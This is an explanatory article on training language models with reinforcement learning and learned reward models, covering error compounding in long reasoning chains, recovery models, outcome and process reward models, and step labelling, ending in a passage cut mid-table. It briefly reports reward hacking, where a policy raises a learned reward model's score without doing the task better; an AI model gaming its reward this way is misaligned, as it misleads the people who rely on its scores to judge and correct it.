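# Reinforcement learning with a learned reward model as a way to correct errors in long reasoning chains

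## What is the claim, and what does a reader need to know to test it?

Reinforcement learning with a learned reward model is a method of training language models. The model attempts a task many times, a second model (the reward model) scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Developers first used it widely to teach chatbots which replies people prefer. Since 2024 they have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning to train models that solve problems in mathematics, programming and science. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and researchers call this written work a reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

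A long reasoning chain can contain many kinds of mistakes. One argument for reinforcement learning is that nobody has to list them, because a single score for the finished solution penalizes every kind at once. How far that is true depends on what "corrected" means and on where the score comes from.

### One problem, five traces

A language model writes its trace one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the question and everything written so far. The software draws one token and appends it, and the model then computes new probabilities. In reinforcement learning, such a rule for choosing is called a policy, and Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats a whole solution as a trajectory, a sequence of small decisions that ends in an answer. This procedure never deletes text, so a wrong number stays in the trace and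 influences every later token unless the model writes something that rejects it. A step, such as one line of a calculation, consists of many tokens.

Take a short word problem. A garden pump delivers 12 litres a minute. It runs for 1.5 hours on a dry day and for 20 minutes on a wet day. Monday was dry and Tuesday was wet. How many litres did the pump deliver over the two days? The right answer is 1,320, and a model might produce any of these traces:

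| Trace | Text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.5 hours is 90 minutes. Monday: 90 × 12 = 1,080. Tuesday: 20 × 12 = 240. Together: 1,080 + 240 = 1,320. | 1,320 |
| Misread question | 1.5 hours is 90 minutes. Monday: 90 × 12 = 1,080. Tuesday: 20 × 12 = 240. Monday's extra water: 1,080 − 240 = 840. | 840 |
| Wrong conversion | 1.5 hours is 150 minutes. Monday: 150 × 12 = 1,800. Tuesday: 20 × 12 = 240. Together: 1,800 + 240 = 2,040. | 2,040 |
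| Missing case | 1.5 hours is 90 minutes. The day was dry, so the pump delivered 90 × 12 = 1,080. | 1,080 |
| Repaired conversion | 1.5 hours is 150 minutes. Monday: 150 × 12 = 1,800. Wait, an hour has 60 minutes, so 1.5 hours is 90 minutes. Monday: 90 × 12 = 1,080. Tuesday: 20 × 12 = 240. Together: 1,080 + 240 = 1,320. | 1,320 |

Real models fail in much the same ways. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that common errors on word problems include leaving one item out of a sum and misinterpreting the units of an intermediate result. Unit errors seem hard to catch. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted errors in the middle of traces and had various models continue. Arithmetic errors often led to an explicit check or a return to an earlier line, while unit errors frequently "cascade silently". GPT-4o-mini, for instance, accepted a planted value, converted it further and reported 9,600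 seconds. The paper advises some caution about this finding because many of its questions never specify the unit of the answer.

Researchers sort such failures into different categories. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) has five and gives each failed trace one label, for its most critical mistake. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) has eight, the last of which is "other". *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) counts 230 errors of logic, 185 of problem understanding and 135 of arithmetic and algebra, and puts some problems in several classes. Even the bad conversion in the pump problem would be classified differently from paper to paper. *Local Coherence or Global Validity* (2025) puts misinterpreted units under false premises. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, use six types, none of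 them for units, so the same error would have to count as faulty arithmetic or as a number with no source.

Still, when two authors sorted 601 wrong traces by hand, 93.51% fit at least one of those six types. This counts against a loose form of the argument, in which errors are too varied to classify. School arithmetic may have only a few kinds of error, but the possible instances are unlimited. For example, a model could convert 1.5 hours to 150, 105 or 15 minutes. A trainer correcting errors type by type would need a way to detect each type in every new problem, and would still have no remedy for the remaining 6%.

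### Imitation, reward and the source of the score

The simpler way to improve a model's traces is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Trainers collect example solutions and adjust the model to make each next token in them more probable. Given enough traces like the sound one above, the model learns to write similar ones. The adjustment is the same whether an example is correct or faulty. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek also objected that reliance on human-annotated traces makes the method hard to scale, and that imitation limits a model's performance to what its human examples contain.

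Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with attempts. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the cycle to very little: sample multiple answers to multiple questions, adjust the model towards the correct ones, and repeat with the same questions. DeepSeek drew 16 traces for each of 32 questions before every batch of adjustments. Suppose that five of 16 traces on the pump problem end in 1,320. The adjustment makes those five more likely and the other eleven less likely. (How one number at the end reaches the thousands of tokens before it is the business of the learning rule.)

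Learning of this kind is on-policy, which means that the model under training generates the traces. It therefore gets feedback on mistakes it actually makes, whereas an SFT example usually shows somebody else's solution. But the model must already succeed sometimes, because if none of the 16 traces reaches 1,320, the score gives no reason to prefer any of them. Lambert similarly describes the training as turning behaviours that work only occasionally in the original model into robust ones.

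The reward is the score for an attempt. An outcome reward is one number for the whole trace, given at the end. It can come from two quite different sources.

A checker is a fixed program that decides whether an answer is right. In one of Lambert's examples, the model must add all the primes below 20. The checker extracts the final number from the response and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 if it isn't, regardless of the reasoning. For computer code, the checker runs the model's function on inputs with known outputs. A checker for the pump problem would return 1 for the sound trace and the repaired one. It would return 0 for the other three, including the trace that misreads the question but makes no calculation errors.

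No such program can grade an explanation of opportunity cost, Lambert's example of a task without a definitive correct answer. For tasks like this, trainers use a learned reward model, which takes a question and a solution and predicts how good the solution is. An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained on labels for whole solutions, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. Much of the literature calls both checkers and learned models "verifiers". *o1 a technical primer*, an essay on OpenAI's first reasoning model, defines a verifier as a function that returns the probability that a finished answer is correct, which can be either a learned reward model or an automatic test.

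A checker compares the answer with something fixed in advance, whereas a learned reward model makes a prediction, and training pushes the policy towards whatever that prediction favours, even when it is wrong. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that they are prone to reward hacking in large training runs, meaning that the policy raises its score without doing the task better. For general requests, where no checker exists, the company did use them, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps of its final reinforcement learning stage.

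Simple rules cannot always check mathematical answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared training on rewards from rule-based verifiers with training on rewards from model-based ones, and found that a strong model-based verifier mattered most where answers were hard to verify. Learned verifiers are therefore difficult to avoid when tasks require more than a numerical answer, and evidence from rule-based verifiers does not necessarily apply to them.

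### The claim and its three readings

The argument is that training on success works against all failures at once, without anyone having to list or diagnose them. A reasoning trace can go wrong in more ways than anyone can write down, but success on a given problem is a single condition. A policy rewarded only for meeting that condition loses reward whenever it fails, including in ways nobody foresaw.

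*DeepSeek-R1* comes close to this position. In its first experiment, the reward depended only on the final answer, apart from a bonus for correct formatting, and there was no constraint on the reasoning. The paper credits the result to "the right incentives" rather than explicit teaching. But those incentives came from a checker, so the result supports the argument for outcome rewards in general and only indirectly supports using a learned reward model.

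The pump traces also illustrate an objection to the argument. Three of them receive the same score of 0 for different errors, since one misreads the problem, another converts hours to minutes incorrectly, and the third overlooks Tuesday. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on making the decisions of AI agents auditable, argues that one number per attempt leaves it unclear why an answer was wrong or which hidden assumption failed, and that an adjustment that fixes an error in one context may introduce a bias in another. The first point is true, but training can still correct the error. Over many attempts, traces that differ in little except the conversion will receive different scores, and the policy can shift without anyone identifying the cause. The second point is more serious because a rising average score could conceal such side effects.

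A reader also needs to know what "corrected in one way" means. The phrase can refer to a single test of success, a single method of repair, or a single correct path, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

On the most modest reading, the claim is that a single test can correct different kinds of error. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in an interview with Sequoia Capital that a Sudoku has many possible fillings, but the correct one is easy to recognise. He was explaining why it helps a model to think for longer, but the same gap between finding an answer and checking it makes an outcome reward easy to compute. To test this reading, researchers need to use the same score to train models that make different kinds of error, and see whether all of them improve.

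Misra and colleagues have come nearest to doing so. They took correct solutions from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and wrote a program that planted one error of a chosen type in the first or last equation and carried the wrong number through to the end. They then fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small open model with about a billion parameters, on 361 versions of the data. The versions differed in the type and place of the error, in the share of spoiled examples, and in whether the trace, the answer or both were wrong. Average accuracy fell from 43.61% with clean examples to 13.80% when every example was spoiled. Next came reinforcement learning on the original problems, with an exact-match checker as the main measure of success. Accuracy returned to about 60% at every level of corruption, and even the worst version finished only 1.83 percentage points below the clean start. (All these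 figures allow the model two tries at each problem.)

One kind of reward, which carried no information about the planted errors, thus made up for all six types. This is good evidence for the single test, but it has limits. The most damaging versions kept a sound trace and swapped only the final answer, so part of the recovery was probably the model learning to report the number that the trace had already reached. Answer accuracy also doesn't show how sound the recovered traces were. The recovery depended on SFT as well as the reward. Reinforcement learning reached only 35.00% without any SFT, but 69.30% after SFT on eight three-line examples of false addition, such as 655 plus 115 equals 26. Misra and colleagues conclude that imitation supplies the form of a trace and reinforcement learning its function. The experiment used one small model, one easy set of problems and no learned reward model.

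A stronger claim is that the model has acquired a habit of repair, one general routine (notice, go back, retry) that works on a bad conversion as well as on a forgotten Tuesday. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) made roughly this claim for o1, saying that the model "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes" through reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not disclose the reward. *o1 a technical primer* quotes Brown as saying that his team was still working out how to enable such behaviours when the model arrived at them on its own. A commenter on the primer warned against relying on isolated sentences from a marketing announcement, and another replied that the published traces, full of "wait" and "alternatively", suggest more than hype.

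*DeepSeek-R1* includes a trace from a model in mid-training that breaks off with "Wait, wait" and starts an algebra problem again. The algebra shown before the interruption is correct, so the example shows the model going back but contains no visible mistake for it to repair. A proper test has to start from traces with a known error and count how often the model recovers, before and after training. Final accuracy cannot settle the matter, because a checker gives the same score to a trace that was correct throughout and one that was repaired.

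The boldest and weakest reading of the claim is that there is a single correct path, so that sound traces resemble one another while faulty ones vary. *TRACES* (2026), a study of when to cut a model's reasoning short, sorted the steps of solutions to mathematics problems by type and found that the sequence of types varied more in incorrect traces, which also looped more often. Testing this reading would take many correct solutions to the same problem, because it concerns variety between traces and the study measured variety within each one. Even the pump problem has more than one correct solution: a model can work out the litres for each day and add them, or add 90 and 20 minutes first and multiply 110 by 12. Both give 1,320, so an outcome reward would score them equally.

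## Why do errors build up in a long chain of reasoning?

The pump problem takes about four steps, but a proof or a large program can take hundreds, and every step is another chance to go wrong. For this reason, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, declared in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". ("Autoregressive" means writing token by token.) He thought that only a major redesign would help, and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the claim in September 2025.

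### LeCun's formula

Suppose that every step has the same chance e of going wrong. One step is sound with probability 1 − e, two steps with probability (1 − e)², and a chain of n steps with probability

(1 − e)^n

At an error rate of e = 1% per step, 37% of 100-step chains stay free of errors, but only 0.7% of 500-step chains do. Half of all chains contain an error by step 69. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, approximates this half-life as ln(2)/e. Halving the error rate therefore only doubles the chain length a model can manage.

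LeCun defines e as the chance of error per token, while here it is the chance per step. The formula works for both as long as n counts the same unit. A 1% chance of error in a 20-token step is roughly 0.05% per token.

Miranda lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error can be undone. In the pump problem, a constant rate would mean that the model is as likely to make a mistake converting hours to minutes as adding two numbers. Independence would mean that writing "150 minutes" doesn't make the model more likely to make another mistake. And if errors couldn't be undone, the trace in which the model recovers by noting that an hour has 60 minutes could not exist. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

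Fridman asked LeCun there whether the truth, being so common in the training text, would bring a model back to correct answers. LeCun said no, because he thought fine-tuning might cover 80% of the questions people ask, but the remaining prompts are so numerous that training can cover only a tiny part of them. This is a reason to expect that e will never reach zero for every prompt, but it is little evidence about whether a model can recover from an error in the middle of an answer.

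### A model with repair

To allow for recovery, let a chain be in one of two states, on track or off track. At each step, a chain that is on track goes off with probability e, and a chain that is off track gets back with probability r. Write p(n) for the chance of being on track after n steps. There are two ways to be on track one step later: the chain was on track and stayed there, or it was off track and recovered. So

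p(n + 1) = (1 − e) · p(n) + r · (1 − p(n)) = r + (1 − e − r) · p(n)

This rule leaves one value unchanged. Setting p(n + 1) equal to p(n) and solving gives r/(r + e), and each further step multiplies the distance from that value by 1 − e − r. The chain starts on track, so p(0) = 1 and the distance at the start is e/(r + e). Hence

p(n) = r/(r + e) + (e/(r + e)) · (1 − e − r)^n

If r = 0, this reduces to LeCun's formula. If r is positive, the second term approaches zero as the chain gets longer, and the first term remains.

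| Error rate e | Recovery rate r | On track after 100 steps | On track after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 61% | 8% |
| 1% | 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 95% | 95% |

Without recovery, halving the error rate e from 1% to 0.5% raises success at 100 steps from 37% to 61%, but success still falls toward zero as the chain grows. If e stays at 1%, a recovery rate r of 10% keeps success near 91% however long the chain gets. Even at r = 1%, when an error lasts 100 steps on average, success levels off at 50%. The long-run success rate depends only on the ratio of r to e, so for a model that can already recover, doubling r has the same long-run effect as halving e. Training can therefore help by lowering e or raising r, but experiments are needed to determine whether outcome rewards raise r.

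Final accuracy doesn't distinguish chains that never went off track from those that did and recovered. With an error rate of e = 1% per step and a recovery rate of r = 10% per step, 91% of chains are on track after 100 steps, including 37% that never went off track and 54% that recovered.

The two-state model optimistically assumes that every error stays repairable forever. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds a third state, permanent failure. In its example, a sound run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and an error has a 5% chance of becoming a permanent failure. Success then decays to zero unless the repair probability r is 100%, as LeCun predicts, but much more slowly. Raising r from 0 to 10% would cut the long-run loss from 3% of surviving runs per step to about 0.9%.

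In real traces, an error often does not lead to a wrong answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, altered one step, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. The model corrected the error in about 27% of cases, reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45%, and carried the error through to a wrong answer in 28%. A cruder, rule-based classification of the same continuations put this last share at 43%. These are shares of whole continuations, not rates per step, so 27% cannot be used directly as r. The cases where the model didn't mention the error are also ambiguous, because the altered step may never have influenced the answer. Using a single r is also a simplification if, as *Fragile Thoughts* suggested, models catch arithmetic errors more readily than unit errors.

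### What good examples leave out

A low recovery rate could come from the training data. SFT on sound traces teaches a model how to continue from "1.5 hours is 90 minutes", but not from an error such as "1.5 hours is 150 minutes". Researchers in imitation learning, who train machines to copy an expert's behaviour, found this problem well before it appeared in language models. A learner that copies a good driver who always stays in the middle of the road has no example to follow once it drifts towards the verge.

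*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates a result from Ross and Bagnell (2010) on how errors can build up. Suppose a learner departs from the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters. Over T steps, its expected total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The chance of a slip is about Tε, and a slip can land the learner in situations it has never seen, where it may get every remaining step wrong. That is up to T further mistakes, and T times Tε is T²ε. If slips did no lasting harm, the excess would be only Tε.

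The growth with the square of the length is a worst case, but it can happen. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one, having practised only with correct previous items. At ε = 0.1%, his formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes over 100 steps and 17.7 over 200, whereas independent slips would give 0.1 and 0.2. Summing the two-state model over all steps gives the same formula when r equals e. In that case, the learner has no skill at recovering and returns to the right sequence only by making a second mistake.

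Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as a remedy. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then attempts the task itself, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reached, including the bad ones. The learner adds these corrections to the earlier examples, retrains on the whole collection, and repeats the cycle. The excess cost now grows roughly as uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the learner reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can correct a mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the excess cost grows only in proportion to the length T. If even the expert cannot, u may be as large as T, and the excess cost again grows with the square of the length.

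Like the two-state model, DAgger therefore depends on recovery being possible. Reinforcement learning is also on-policy, but the learner receives only a score instead of the expert's next step.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the T² bound, which for years had seemed to apply to imitation in general, is due largely to the loss the learner minimises. The older analysis counts wrong actions, but language models learn by minimising the logarithmic loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The token losses add up to the loss for the whole trace, so training limits the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in it.

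Under this loss, and with n example traces, Foster and colleagues bound the learner's shortfall in reward by a constant times R · log|Π| / n, where R is the largest total reward a trace can earn and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the trace affects this bound only through R. If every step earns reward, R and the bound grow linearly with length, not quadratically. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, R is 1 and the bound does not depend on length.

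This result holds only if the same policy governs every step, as it does in a language model. The learner must also be able to copy the expert exactly, which may not be true of a small model trained on a much stronger model's traces. Finally, the expert must always act the same way in the same situation, and people writing out solutions do not. For experts who vary, Foster and colleagues prove that error can grow with the square of the length when every step earns reward, although a condition much like recoverability again prevents this. Their experiments fit the theory fairly well. Imitators of a simulated walking robot and of an expert at an Atari game did no worse on longer runs. Results for text generation were largely independent of length, though "more nuanced".

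So the error from imitation learning does not have to grow with the square of the chain's length. Whether errors in real language models lead to more errors is an empirical question.

### The running-sum experiment

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests models on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and reports the running total. The models were Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and in the main runs they had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

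Sinha and colleagues had models update a running total over many turns. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of the runs by the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of mistakes after 15 turns. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, the share of runs without mistakes would have fallen below half only after 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Wrong totals carried forward cannot explain this decline, because each turn was scored on whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was wrong.

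Errors might build up because long texts are harder to handle, or because earlier mistakes encourage new ones. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length does some harm. This drop was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, and larger size did not reduce this effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

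Unlike ordinary models, Qwen3 models in thinking mode had been trained with reinforcement learning, and their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to succeed at the task rather than produce a likely continuation, or the models may have had less of their earlier output in context, since the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns. The comparison used finished models and did not isolate the effect of the training or its reward, so it cannot show which explanation is right. However, two findings favour the second explanation and suggest that the models ignored old errors rather than repairing them. The thinking models' traces did not refer back to earlier answers, and ordinary models also improved when they were given only the most recent turns.

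Prompting the models to recheck the previous total in each turn helped little. Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of context space. The thinking Qwen3 models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

*Contextual Drag* (2026) gives another reason not to regard thinking as a cure, since noticing an error is evidently not enough to escape it. It tested models on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24, with a wrong draft already in the prompt. The draft often lowered accuracy even when the model had explicitly judged it incorrect. In those attempts, models in the Nemotron family partly recovered and sometimes did better than with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal accuracy. Confidence is not reliable protection either. *Pigeonholing* (2026) correlated each model's accuracy on the same problems with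 and without its own earlier mistakes in view. For Gemma2 9B, the correlation was about 0.3 after two mistakes and had vanished after ten, though for Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 0.73 after two.

Errors also cluster in reasoning traces where none were planted. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that models made errors in tracking a changing state in 3.1% of steps after a correct step and 8.9% of steps after an error. Hard passages that produce several errors in a row could explain this difference, but the results Sinha and colleagues got by planting errors make it more likely that one error helps cause the next.

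The chance of a completely flawless chain, which LeCun's formula estimates, depends only on the error rate before the first error. Positive correlation between errors therefore doesn't reduce it, and *The Deterministic Horizon* notes that such clustering would if anything increase the share of flawless chains. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that the formula overestimates how long a model stays accurate because errors are positively correlated. Clustering does make recovery harder, since a chain that has made one error is then more likely to make others, and in the two-state model this means a lower r.

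### What survives of the argument

The assumption of a constant error rate also fits the evidence poorly, and on some tasks LeCun's formula is too optimistic. His slide cites multiplication experiments by Dziri and co-workers, in which accuracy was 59% with three-digit numbers and 4% with four-digit numbers. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) points out that no single error rate can produce both figures. The four-digit problem would need about six times as many steps, but long multiplication only goes from 9 products of digits to 16. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that accuracy on repetitive tasks falls sharply, typically somewhere between 10 and 300 repetitions, and more steeply than independent errors would allow.

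It can also be too pessimistic. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that n is the wrong length to count. In the studies they draw on, only 5% to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context, and the others become easier to predict as the text grows. The chance of success then depends on the number of consequential choices. If that number stops growing, extra length doesn't lower the chance of success. But if consequential choices remain a fixed tenth of all tokens, the chance of success still falls exponentially, with a tenth of the exponent. This may well happen in a proof where every line introduces something new.

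A chain of reasoning succeeds only if no step ruins it for good. Its chance of success is the product, over all steps, of one minus the chance that the step ruins the chain, given that no earlier step has. This holds even if those chances vary or depend on earlier steps. If they never fall below some fixed positive level, the chance of success shrinks at least exponentially as the chain grows. LeCun's slide defines e similarly, as the chance that a token leads outside the set of correct answers. An error that the model later corrects doesn't count under that definition, so e is the rate of fatal errors. The slide doesn't estimate this rate, which may be far below the rate of visible errors.

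The rate of unrepaired errors per step can be very low on easy tasks. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words at once, each standing for a number, and let them reason. They looked for the longest list each model could sum with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering without written reasoning, managed no more than six. If LeCun's formula held, GPT-5's result would imply about one unrepaired error in 10,000 steps, and at that rate 95% of 500-step chains would end correctly. Adding small numbers is about as easy as a step can be, so the figure is weak evidence about proofs, but it shows that an autoregressive model can carry out a long chain of steps before its accuracy collapses.

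Sinha and colleagues also use the formula for the opposite purpose, to show how much a small gain in accuracy can help. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a short test, but it extends the length at which half the chains are still free of errors from 69 steps to 693. For systems that work with a strict checker, Miranda proposes measuring success at many lengths to see whether LeCun's formula or the two-state model fits better.

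LeCun's own remedy is similar to a learned reward model, even though he advises researchers in his slides to abandon reinforcement learning in most cases. In the interview he described a network that outputs a single number, which is low when an answer suits the question and high when it does not. A system would search for an answer with a low number before writing any text. Like a reward model, the network would learn to score finished answers, but LeCun would use the score to choose each answer and not to train the policy.

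## How does a learned reward model score a chain of reasoning?

A network learns to score answers from examples known to be good or bad. In school mathematics, these examples are easy to produce because a program can compare each final answer with the correct one. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used such examples to train an outcome reward model (ORM), which they called a verifier. Like LeCun, they thought that a solution that goes wrong soon becomes unrecoverable. They had one model write many solutions and the verifier choose among them.

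### Learning from final answers

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-3 models and the GSM8K word problems, which take two to eight steps each. They first fine-tuned a generator on example solutions, stopping after two passes through the data because its solutions became too similar with more training. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, and a program marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. The verifier, another language model with a small extra output for the score, learned to predict these marks. For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest.

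When a verifier chose among its solutions, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion, a gain roughly equal to that from a thirtyfold increase in size. The verifier did not help when there were few training problems. Its scores were not used to train the generator, so the result shows the effect of choosing between solutions, not of reinforcement learning.

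To train an ORM, let y be the mark for a solution, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let r be the predicted score, between 0 and 1. The usual loss is the cross-entropy

L = −[y · log r + (1 − y) · log(1 − r)]

A score of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the solution is right and 2.30 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes are expensive.

This loss turns the score into a probability, even partway through a trace. In the pump problem, the trace that keeps the wrong conversion and the trace that repairs it both begin "1.5 hours is 150 minutes. Monday: 150 × 12 = 1,800." The ORM must give this shared opening a single score, although the first trace is marked 0 and the second 1. If 20 of 100 traces with this opening reach 1,320, the average loss is −0.2 · log r − 0.8 · log(1 − r), which is lowest at r = 0.2. Squared error, which Cobbe and colleagues used by default, is lowest at the same point,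 and they found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

Their verifier was trained to predict, after every token, whether the whole solution would be marked correct. Its score after "1,800" therefore estimates how often traces that begin this way succeed. This is the value of that point in the trace, the chance that the policy succeeds if it continues from there. *GLoRe* (Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) explains that if the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, the expected reward equals the probability of getting one. Long openings hardly ever repeat word for word, so the accuracy of the ORM's estimate depends on how well it generalises from similar openings.

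Scoring after every token was harder to learn than scoring complete solutions, but it eventually gave better results. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that per-token scoring encouraged the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorising answers. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, helped the verifier that scored complete solutions perform about as well.

In one hand-picked example, the score dropped when a solution that had started well stated that somebody spent $64 on purchases that add up to $88. In another, the verifier gave a low score to a solution with a correct final answer but a faulty explanation, which a checker that looked only at the answer would have passed. But the verifier also approved a solution that subtracted a sum from the price of the wrong jewel. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a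 large verifier, which Cobbe and colleagues took as a sign that the verifier may often rely on coarse heuristics. Accuracy began to fall once the verifier had more than 400 solutions to choose from, presumably because a wider search turns up more wrong solutions that it scores highly.

### Why an ORM is too pessimistic about steps

A value depends on which model continues the trace. If the model that wrote the training solutions almost always fails at division, an ORM will give a division problem a low score before the first step. That score is a fair forecast, but it doesn't show whether any step is wrong. Havrilla and colleagues wanted to find the first error in a draft so that another model could rewrite the solution from there. They looked for the first step with a score below 0.5, but found that the ORM often flagged sound steps because it predicted that the original model would fail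 later.

The stepwise outcome reward model (ORM) addresses this problem by changing the labels. The original model writes eight continuations from each step of a solution, and the step is labeled good if at least one reaches the right answer. This is meant to estimate whether a perfect solver could still succeed from that point. Suppose a sound step leads into a difficult division, and the model succeeds from there 20% of the time. An ordinary ORM learns to score the step at about 0.2. But at least one of eight continuations succeeds 83% of the time, so the stepwise ORM is usually trained on a positive label for that step.

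With a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on GSM8K, accuracy in judging steps rose from 73% with the ordinary ORM to 81% with the stepwise ORM. This comparison favours the stepwise ORM, because the test labels came from the same eight-continuation procedure as its training labels. Repair success is a more independent check. A model that rewrote wrong drafts from the flagged step fixed slightly more of them when the stepwise ORM located the error (28.3%) than when the ordinary ORM did (26.2%).

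The stepwise ORM was worse than the ordinary ORM at judging finished solutions, with 80% accuracy against 85%. Havrilla and colleagues think the same bias that makes the ordinary ORM worse at judging steps helps it here. If most solutions involving division are wrong, a model that marks all of them as wrong will usually be right about the final answer.

### Where labels for steps come from

A process reward model (PRM) is trained on a label for every step, and its loss is the same cross-entropy summed over the steps. These labels are hard to obtain. In PRM800K, an early collection, human experts labelled each step. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes it as high in quality but expensive, slow to produce and hard to extend to fields that need specialist knowledge.

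Annotators can label a chain by finding its first significant error instead of judging every step separately. For the PRMs in *AutoPRM* (2024), this meant the first step that is incorrect or that rules out the right solution unless the model revises it. All steps before the error counted as correct and all later ones as incorrect. This saves work and does little harm if solutions never recover from the error.

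In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) labelled reasoning steps without human annotators. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, and measured it much as Havrilla and colleagues did at about the same time. A separate model, the completer, wrote eight continuations from each step. The soft label is the share of continuations that reached the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if any of them did. They labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to problems from MATH, a harder collection.

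They trained the PRM on hard labels, mainly for convenience, since a language model can learn them as two special tokens. The PRM then chose among 256 solutions by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to each of 500 MATH problems. Its choice was right for 44.5% of the problems, against 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for a majority vote. On GSM8K the lead over the ORM was only 93.2% to 91.8%. (Whether a PRM also trains a better policy is a separate question.)

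Ranking whole solutions with a PRM requires combining its step scores into one number. Wang and colleagues used the lowest score. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the scores, treating each as the probability that its step is free of errors. If all 100 steps of a trace score 0.99, the lowest score is 0.99 but the product is 0.37. The product follows LeCun's formula, with one minus the step's score in place of the error rate, so it penalises long traces even when every step scores highly.

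### A valid step and a promising step

Human marks usually record whether a step is valid, whereas continuations measure whether success is still possible or likely. A valid step can therefore get a low soft label if it commits the model to a calculation it usually gets wrong, and the chance of success can stay high after an invalid step if the model tends to correct the error.

This second case is a serious problem for models that recover well. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* found that a model still reached the right answer in about 72% of cases after one step had been altered. If that chance were the same for every altered step, at least one of eight continuations would succeed more than 99.99% of the time, and hard labels would mark nearly all the planted errors as good. The chance surely varies from step to step, so the procedure would catch some errors, but it would catch fewer the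 better the completer is at recovering. The completer in *Math-Shepherd*, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on example solutions, probably recovered less often than today's reasoning models.

Some labelling rules allow a good step to correct an earlier mistake. *VersaPRM* (2025), for example, defines a good step as one that is accurate, easy to verify, suited to what came before and reasonable as a direction. The pump trace that repairs its own conversion shows how much the choice of rule affects the labels. The numbers in the second column of this table are invented, and the other labels come from applying each rule.

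| Step | Successful continuations out of 8 | Hard label | First-error rule | Rule that allows repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours is 150 minutes. | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Monday: 150 × 12 = 1,800. | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
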